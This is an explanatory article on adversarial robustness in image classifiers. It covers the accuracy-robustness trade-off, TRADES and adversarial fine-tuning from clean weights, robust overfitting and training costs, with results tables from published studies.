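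| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 12.7% | 43.3% | 56.0% |
| Leading RobustBench entry, 2024 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

Adversarial training in 2017 more than halved the boundary error but more than doubled the natural error. The 2024 model has about a fifth of the ordinary network's boundary error, and its natural error is only one percentage point higher.

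The split holds for every classifier by simple counting, so it can't show whether lowering one part must raise the other, which depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues give an example where it must. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible. Photographs would behave like this only if pictures of different classes were nearly identical in every pixel.

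### Useful but fragile features

A trade-off can also arise when typical examples of the two classes are far apart. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for artificial data with one strong feature and d weak ones:

y = +1 or −1, with equal probability

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₍d+1₎ drawn independently from N(ηy, 1)

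N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature x₁ has the right sign 95% of the time, and each weak feature only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy does best by relying on this average.

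Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. By moving each weak feature 0.06 against the label, the attacker shifts their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature has size 1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

No other classifier escapes the problem. Consider an input with x₁ = +1 whose weak features have mean −0.03. On clean data it comes from class −1 and is one of the 5% of examples whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack it comes from class +1 and is one of the 95% whose strong feature is right, with its weak features shifted. The two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier must treat them alike. Answering −1 helps with the 5% on clean data and gives up the 95% under attack. This leads to the bound

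robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using x₁ alone. These limits hold regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network. However, in this example, giving up only about 5 points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost zero to 95%. The clean accuracy lost is the amount the fragile features add beyond the robust one, as in the linear example with two inputs. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar result for a broader family of models, in which the trade-off disappears if the fragile features do.

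Whether photographs contain such features is an empirical question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If each image has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average on clean images that does not stay positive under attack.

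To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, they picked a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a frog, for example, still looked like a frog but carried the label "ship". They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

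| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random targets make the visible content almost useless for learning, so a network relying on it would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, where every frog might be labeled a ship, the visible content always points to the wrong class, and a network relying on it would do worse than chance. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary test images and predict their labels.

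This is good evidence that useful, fragile features exist, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a classifier must lose without them. Two features can each predict the label well and still carry the same information, so dropping one may not reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting, very similar to their theoretical model, where ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

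Fragile features don't explain all adversarial examples. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on these images gave substantial robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated this and measured only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. It also describes adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. Removing such blind spots need not reduce clean accuracy.

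### The distance between classes

If images of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier can keep its decision boundary away from all of them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation in four image collections, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. For every image, they found the nearest training image of a different class in ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

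| Collection | Twice the usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All these distances are larger than 2ε, so the perturbation sets around images of different classes do not overlap. (The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

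Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier always exists for separated data. Suppose that different classes are at least 2r apart and that the classifier chooses the class with the member closest to the input. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image's own class remains the closest. On the CIFAR-10 training images, this classifier would make no mistakes up to a radius of 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual ε.

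But the classifier in the proof requires access to every member of every class, including the test images and their labels. Given only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the label of the most similar training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be closer to examples of another class than to those of its own, even when the classes are well separated. A nearest-neighbour classifier then misclassifies that image even without an attack.

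Separation implies little about learning, as a control experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distances between images with different labels were still 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from test to training images, both well above 2ε = 0.062. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists even for random labels, which no method could learn to predict on new images. The average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label was also almost the same with real labels (0.479) as with random ones (0.475), so distance in pixel space evidently has little to do with what a CIFAR-10 image shows.

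Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They argued that the data of Tsipras and colleagues are unrealistic because normal distributions extend without limit, so the two classes overlap. The classes do overlap in the full distribution, but Yang and colleagues measured samples. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the Tsipras distribution with the numbers used above, the nearest two from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, far above 2ε = 0.12. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although the trade-off provably exists for this distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution.

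Human vision is a better reason for optimism. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that people can't see these perturbations, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. Human performance therefore shows that a classifier can combine robustness with high clean accuracy, though perhaps without the last few points of accuracy that an ordinary network achieves.

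### The size of the network

In the linear example, a straight boundary had to give up 10 points that a broken boundary could keep. According to *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), earlier theoretical work had found that vulnerability in general has the same cause and that a richer set of classifiers could fix it.

Standard image networks already seem expressive enough to be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues robustly trained a WideResNet-40-10 with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under 10-step PGD on those images. Training with the test images is useless for building a classifier, but the result shows that an ordinary architecture can represent a decision boundary that stays a safe distance from all of them. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance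 Nets* (2021) similarly proves that a special two-layer network with one hidden unit per example can guarantee 100% robust accuracy on any separated dataset.

Both networks could memorise the examples, and a boundary that also works for new images may be more complicated than one that only fits a fixed set of examples. The results therefore rule out only the simplest version of the explanation, that the network is not flexible enough to fit the data robustly.

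### Too few examples

The same architecture does much worse when the test images are kept out of training. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images. Ordinary training reached 93.8% clean test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the adversarially trained network's clean test accuracy to 85.2% and barely changed its robust accuracy. At least part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from poor generalisation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

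Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out why robustness can need more examples. In their model, the two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at θ* and −θ*. Each coordinate of the centre is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4), up to a constant, which is about 7 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The noise is much larger than the signal in any one coordinate, but a linear classifier combines all the coordinates. A single labelled example, used directly as the weights, is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

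Those weights contain the noise of that one example. On clean data its effects mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them add up, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The resulting shift in the score is roughly ε × d × d^(1/4), compared with a true signal of about d. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the signal exceeds the shift once n is larger than roughly ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this number is enough, up to a constant, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension, while clean accuracy needs only one example.

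The number of extra examples needed for robustness can depend on the classifier. In a second data model, where every input coordinate is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. A classifier that first rounds each perturbed coordinate back to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples. MNIST images are mostly pure black and white, which may be why robustness is so much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

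This accounts for low robust accuracy, but it doesn't explain why clean accuracy should fall. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how too little data can cause that as well, even if every perturbed example has a correct label and the true rule is perfectly robust. Here is an instance of their three-dimensional example, with numbers filled in. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. Many linear rules fit it, and the learner takes the one with the smallest weights, y = x₃. Now add a perturbed version of the input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both points give

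y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃

The added point has improved the weight on x₁ but put a false weight on x₂. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero, the average squared error on new data changes from Var(x₁) to (Var(x₁) + Var(x₂))/4. The error therefore rises whenever Var(x₂) is more than three times Var(x₁). Fitting correct but local information can thus make the rule less accurate elsewhere. This harm disappears once the training points cover every direction.

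*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates the same effect with a staircase. A straight line fitted to a few points follows the overall slope of the stairs well. A curve that must also stay flat around each point fits the steps those points lie on but is very inaccurate between them.

If this is the main cause, the loss in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did. But Tsipras and colleagues, using ℓ2 perturbations, reported that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and lowered it once they were plentiful. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved that in some simple classification problems, more data helps against weak attacks, can help or hurt against medium ones, and almost immediately hurts against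 strong ones. So nobody can safely extend the CIFAR-10 trend to an infinite training set. Still, the high clean accuracy of the 2024 model with 300 million synthetic images suggests that at ordinary values of ε, a good part of the loss comes from a lack of data.

### Solutions that training misses

Training produces one of the many classifiers that fit the data, and the most accurate ones can differ greatly in robustness. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example in which many straight lines separate the two classes perfectly, but only one keeps the largest possible distance from both.

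Clean training can move a classifier away from robust solutions even after it classifies every training example correctly. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The smallest margin in the training set kept growing, as theory predicts for this kind of classifier, but the average margin fell, and kept falling after the training error reached zero. They saw a similar pattern in deep networks. They do not consider the conflict universal, since symmetrical data can avoid it.

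At least some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from enforcing the full ε around images where doing so adds almost no robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identified the CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could cause it to misclassify. Training with much smaller perturbations, or none, on just those images hardly changed the final robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction in perturbation size improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness.

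### What a clean start can change

Starting from a clean classifier doesn't change the network's architecture, so the network can still represent the same set of classifiers. If the clean training used the same images, it also adds no information about the task, though pre-training on a larger collection would add some. A clean start therefore can't remove a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that the data impose, but it can change which of the available classifiers training reaches.

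Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that it helps the network keep features that adversarial training would otherwise never learn. They assume each class has two features, such as the headlights and the wheels of a car. A fraction 1 − μ of the images contain both features, μ/2 contain only the first, and μ/2 contain only the second. The network learns the first feature before the second.

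Under clean training, learning the second feature always helps, because the network then recognises the μ/2 of images that contain nothing else. Under attack it may not. A newly learned feature brings along a contaminated part that an attacker can exploit, as in feature purification, and so it creates a new weakness in images that the network could already recognise. Let A(m, k) be the probability that the network gives to the correct class when m features support it and an attack of strength k supports a wrong one:

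A(m, k) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + e^(kS))

Here S is the total size of the contamination. The attacker can use a fraction k₁ of it through the first feature and k₂ through the second. Learning the second feature raises the average robust error if

(1 − μ) · [A(1, k₁) − A(2, k₁ + k₂)] > (μ/2) · A(1, k₂)

The left side is the loss on images with both features, and the right side is the gain on images with only the second. For their example, Zhou and Pei take μ = 0.4, S = 3, k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.8. The loss is then 0.6 × (0.525 − 0.214), or about 0.19, and the gain is 0.2 × 0.198, or about 0.04. The network does better under attack without the second feature. (Their printed calculation has an exponent of 2.9 where these values give 3.3, but the conclusion is the same.)

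The obstacle exists only while the second feature is badly contaminated. With the other values unchanged, learning this feature leaves the robust error unchanged at a k₂ of about 0.5. At k₂ = 0.3, where it is as clean as the first feature, learning it lowers the robust error by 0.12. A network trained adversarially from random weights would have to go through a stage in which the feature does harm, whereas a clean pre-trained network already has both features and adversarial training only has to purify them.

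The inequality doesn't guarantee that it will, though. Suppose both features of the clean network start at k = 0.8. The average probability of the correct class under attack is then 0.11. Discarding the second feature raises it to 0.16, and purifying both to k = 0.3 raises it to 0.54. Purification helps much more, but discarding the feature also helps, and the model doesn't determine which of the two gradient descent will do.

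Other simplifications also limit the argument. Zhou and Pei chose the values of k₁, k₂ and S rather than measuring them in a network. Their model compares the error before and after a whole feature appears, whereas real training takes small steps. The model also leaves out memorisation. Adversarially trained networks can fit nearly all their clean training images (99.8% in Yang and colleagues' experiment), so a missing feature would have to show up as poor accuracy on new images. The argument gives a plausible reason for a clean start to help, but we can't use it to predict by how much.

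Zhou and Pei built a training method on this idea, called Contrastive Knowledge Transfer based Adversarial Training (CKTAT). It trains a clean network T, copies its weights into a second network S, and trains S on adversarial images x′ with the loss

KL(T^τ(x), S(x′)) + β · KL(S(x), S(x′))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The first term makes the answer on the adversarial image match the clean network's answer on the original, softened by a temperature τ so that it is easier to imitate. The second term makes S answer alike on both images. With τ = 5 and β = 6, they removed one ingredient at a time on CIFAR-10:

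| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.45% | 56.80% |
| Without the clean starting weights | 82.50% | 55.72% |
| Without the clean network's answers | 82.20% | 55.34% |
| Without the consistency term | 86.54% | 54.23% |

Removing the clean starting weights lowered clean and robust accuracy by about one point each. The clean network's outputs were still used in that test, so the figure isolates the effect of the starting weights and may understate the overall contribution of clean training. However, the copied weights had already undergone full clean training, and Zhou and Pei report no repeated runs, so the difference could be partly due to longer training or chance. The gain in clean accuracy is similar to the 0.9 to 2.1 points that Allen-Zhu and Li found for clean starting weights, though robust accuracy hardly changed in their tests.

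A network's size also affects how well it can learn from a clean one. Zhou and Pei tried five existing methods with a clean network as the teacher. On a ResNet-18, four of the five lowered both clean and PGD accuracy compared with standard adversarial training. On the much larger WideResNet-34-10, four raised both. So a small network may be able to fit its training images robustly and still have trouble learning everything a clean network has learned. Even with Zhou and Pei's full method, clean accuracy is 83.45%, more than 11 points below the roughly 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches with ordinary training. The clean starting weights account for only about one point of difference.

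## The basic procedure for a classifier that already does its task

A clean classifier that already has the right classes can become robust without any change to its architecture or output layer. The training loop is the min-max procedure of Mądry and colleagues, except that it starts from the clean weights and usually runs for far fewer epochs:

1. Choose the perturbation set, such as every ℓ∞ change of at most 8/255, and the lowest acceptable clean accuracy.
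2. Load the clean model. Set aside some labelled images for validation and measure the model's clean accuracy on them.
3. Take a batch of training images. For each image x, start at a random point in the perturbation set and run several steps of PGD against the current weights to get an altered image x′.
4. Compute the loss, either the cross-entropy on x′ with the original label or the TRADES loss, and update the weights to lower it.
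5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the epoch ends. Then measure clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD on the validation images, and save the weights.
6. Stop after a fixed number of epochs, or earlier if accuracy under PGD keeps falling. Among the saved weights that meet the clean-accuracy limit, keep those with the highest accuracy under PGD. If none meet it, reduce ε or the weight on robustness and start again from the clean model.

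The validation images should be new to the clean model. A clean network usually classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new images. The final test should use another set of images and stronger attacks than the PGD used during training.

A larger ε gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy more. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) took networks already robust at 4/255 and trained them for another 25 epochs at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.6% for a small network and from 75.3% to 71.7% for a large one. Training at a slightly larger ε than the target has a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned one network at 8/255 and another at 10/255, and tested both at 8/255. The network trained at 10/255 had 1.8 points more robust accuracy and 1.6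 points less clean accuracy. The standard practice, according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), is to attack at the full ε from the first epoch, though some recipes raise it gradually.

### Plain adversarial loss or TRADES

The plain adversarial loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and it contains no term for the unaltered one. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of the robust error into natural error and boundary error, has a term for each:

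loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

f(x) is the vector of class probabilities, L is the cross-entropy, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Zhang and colleagues also used the cross-entropy for D, and wrote 1/λ where later papers write β. Many implementations use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises any change in the classifier's answer within the perturbation set, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

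The attack in step 3 also changes. It searches for the x′ whose probabilities differ most from those at x, without using the label. The difference is smallest at x itself, so the gradient there is zero and the attack has to start from x plus a little random noise.

The number β sets the balance between the two terms. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at each of several values, with ε = 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), and tested it with 20-step PGD:

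| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β has quickly diminishing returns. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises robust accuracy by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2, while going from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. Someone who needs at least 85% clean accuracy would choose β = 2 from this table. The algorithm can start from random or pre-trained weights, but a short fine-tuning run would give different numbers, so β would need to be tuned separately for it.

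Most of the robustness advantage first reported for TRADES over plain adversarial training came from when training stopped. Under the same 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 56.6% robust accuracy for a WideResNet trained using TRADES with β = 6 and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, got 57.7% with plain adversarial training on a WideResNet-28-10 by keeping the most robust checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). When they ran both methods and tested them with a slightly stronger attack, the best plain checkpoint had 86.1% clean and 56.8% robust accuracy, against 84.1% and 55.0% for TRADES. The main reason to use TRADES is therefore that β can be adjusted to meet a limit on clean accuracy, while the plain loss is simpler and takes slightly less compute.

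### Attack steps, learning rate and batch normalisation

Each extra attack step slows training. On CIFAR-10, 7 or 10 steps of size 2/255 are common, but fewer seem to be enough on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues started from a clean ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and trained it adversarially for 50 epochs with perturbations of up to 4/255. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Going from one attack step to two raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 47.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 71.0% to 69.1%. In 300-epoch runs, a third step added 0.7 points of robust accuracy.

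The learning rate matters more in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because the starting weights are worth keeping. At the first update the clean network fails on nearly every attacked image, so the adversarial loss is high and a large step could destroy useful features. Singh and colleagues raise the learning rate to its peak of 0.001 over the first 10 of 50 epochs and then lower it smoothly. For already robust networks that only had to adapt to a larger ε, they used a peak of 0.0001. These values are for the AdamW optimiser and do not carry over to plain gradient descent. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each update, can also reduce robustness if it is too high. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%, though lowering it to 0.005 made almost no difference.

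Batch normalisation creates a problem in fine-tuning that does not arise when training from scratch. Its layers rescale the signals inside the network, using the mean and variance of the current batch in training and running averages of these in testing. In a clean model, those averages describe clean images. If fine-tuning updates them on attacked images only, the rescaling may no longer suit clean images, but freezing them may leave it unsuited to attacked ones. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) describes TWINS, a method that trains two linked copies of the network and freezes the averages in one of them.

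Another option is an architecture with layer normalisation, which uses no running averages. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation in one ImageNet network. Robust accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.0% and clean accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.6%. But they trained a new clean model for each architecture, so the result doesn't show what to do with a clean model that already has batch normalisation. For such a model, one can at least measure both accuracies in test mode after each epoch, which will reveal a mismatch in the averages.

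### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training for a long time can make a classifier less robust on new images, whereas long ordinary training rarely makes it worse on them. Rice and colleagues call this effect robust overfitting. They trained the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with 10-step PGD, and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after epoch 100, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%, then declined to 48.6% even though the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling.

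They found the same pattern on other collections. The table compares the most robust checkpoint with the average of the last five epochs:

| Collection and ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
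| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 7 or 8 points, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not reveal the loss. The ImageNet figures come from fine-tuning a published model that was already robust. Its robust accuracy started at 33.6%, rose by a few points and then fell by more than half, though the curves were very noisy.

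Keeping the best checkpoint avoids the damage from overfitting, and a small validation set is enough to find it. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the whole run. Without early stopping, masking out a random patch of each image (cutout) gave 51.2% at the end of training, blending pairs of images (mixup) gave 50.9%, and penalties on large weights did worse. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best robust accuracy was lower. Wider networks had higher best robust accuracy but also overfitted. The only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone was a set of 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, with which the best checkpoint reached 59.8%.

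### Ten epochs with a slow start and a fast decay

Jeddi and colleagues designed their fine-tuning recipe to avoid this overfitting, which they suspected came partly from long stretches at a constant learning rate. To test this, they fine-tuned the same clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six schedules that halved the learning rate at regular intervals and differed only in the length of the interval. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images.

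Their schedule therefore starts with a small learning rate, raises it smoothly over the first few epochs and then lowers it quickly. The slow start is meant to let the network adapt to attacked images without forgetting clean ones, and the fast decay leaves little time for overfitting. Fine-tuning takes ten epochs with the Adam optimiser. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they first trained a WideResNet-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs, and for ImageNet they downloaded a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images.

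They compared the results with adversarial training from scratch and four faster variants of it. "Free" training uses each gradient to update both the weights and the perturbation. "Fast" training uses FGSM from a random starting point. YOPO confines most of the attack's work to the network's first layer, and ATTA reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255:

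| Method | Architecture | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-32-10 | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |
| Free | WideResNet-32-10 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Fast | ResNet-18 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| YOPO | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |
| ATTA | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
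| Fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 |
| Fine-tuning, 500,000 extra images in clean training | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.42% | 52.8% | 486 |

On CIFAR-100, also at 8/255:

| Method | Architecture | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-32-10 | 80% | 0.0% | 817 |
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 82% | 0.0% | about 750 |
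| Adversarial training from scratch | WideResNet-32-10 | 60% | 22.50% | 5,157 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | WideResNet-28-10 | 62% | 20.50% | about 5,000 |
| Free | WideResNet-32-10 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| Fine-tuning at 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 |
| Fine-tuning at 10/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 66.57% | 25.12% | 486 |

On ImageNet the test radius was only 2/255, half the usual limit:

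| Method | Architecture | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 76.04% | 0.13% | not given |
| Adversarial training from scratch | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 |
| Free | ResNet-50 | 64.5% | 43.5% | 52 |
| Fast | ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 43.5% | 12 |
| ATTA | ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 44.5% | not given |
| Fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 |
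| Fine-tuning, clean model trained on about a billion extra images | ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 |

Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on ImageNet. On all three datasets, it kept more clean accuracy than adversarial training from scratch. It was also more robust on the two CIFAR datasets, but 2 points less robust on ImageNet.

The comparison on CIFAR-10 is weaker than it looks because the architectures and the tests differ. Jeddi and colleagues tested their own networks with 20-step PGD. Their figures for fast training are identical to those in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which used a harder test of 50 steps with ten random restarts. Stronger attacks would probably lower the fine-tuned networks' scores.

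The scratch-trained network had also overfitted. Its 45.84% robust accuracy is close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues saw at the end of a full run. Their early-stopped WideResNet-28-10 had 57.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack and 86.1% clean accuracy. The fine-tuned network is about 2 points more accurate than that one on clean images and about 6 points less robust, so it seems to balance the two accuracies differently rather than improve both. Singh and colleagues also remark that short fine-tuning of clean models had not matched the robustness of full adversarial training.

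### The cost of ten epochs

The 486 minutes on CIFAR-10 appear not to include the clean training, which took 780 minutes for a slightly larger network. Fine-tuning alone was 11 times faster than training from scratch, which took 5,418 minutes. Including clean training brings the total to about 1,270 minutes, which is only 4 times faster.

Timings from different machines are hard to compare, so it helps to count passes. One pass means running an image forward through the network and the gradient back. An attack with K steps needs K passes, and the weight update needs one more. Singh and colleagues use this rule to compare training costs:

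passes per training image = epochs × (K + 1)

| Training run | Calculation | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training, 200 epochs | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Adversarial training from scratch, 200 epochs, 7 steps | 200 × 8 | 1,600 |
| The same, stopped after 100 epochs | 100 × 8 | 800 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, 10 epochs, 7 steps | 10 × 8 | 80 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, 10 epochs, FGSM | 10 × 2 | 20 |

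With a clean model already available, ten epochs of fine-tuning take one twentieth of the computation of 200 epochs of adversarial training from scratch. If the clean model must be trained first, the total is 280 passes, 5.7 times fewer than the 1,600 for training from scratch. But robust accuracy in the run by Rice and colleagues peaked soon after epoch 100, so 800 passes is a fairer figure for training from scratch. Compared with that figure, fine-tuning takes 10 times less computation with a ready-made clean model and 2.9 times less without one.

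Measured times roughly follow the rule. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a large transformer for 40 epochs, which took 2.3 hours without attacks and 13.5 hours with 7-step PGD. The increase was about 6 times, compared with 8 times under the rule. Updating only the output layer saved little time because the attacks still took 12 hours.

Short schedules also speed up training from scratch. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 7-step PGD, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. Training took 69 minutes, and the model reached 82.46% clean accuracy and 50.69% robust accuracy under their 50-step test. So part of the saving that Jeddi and colleagues report comes from the short schedule rather than the clean start.

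### Clean starts on ImageNet

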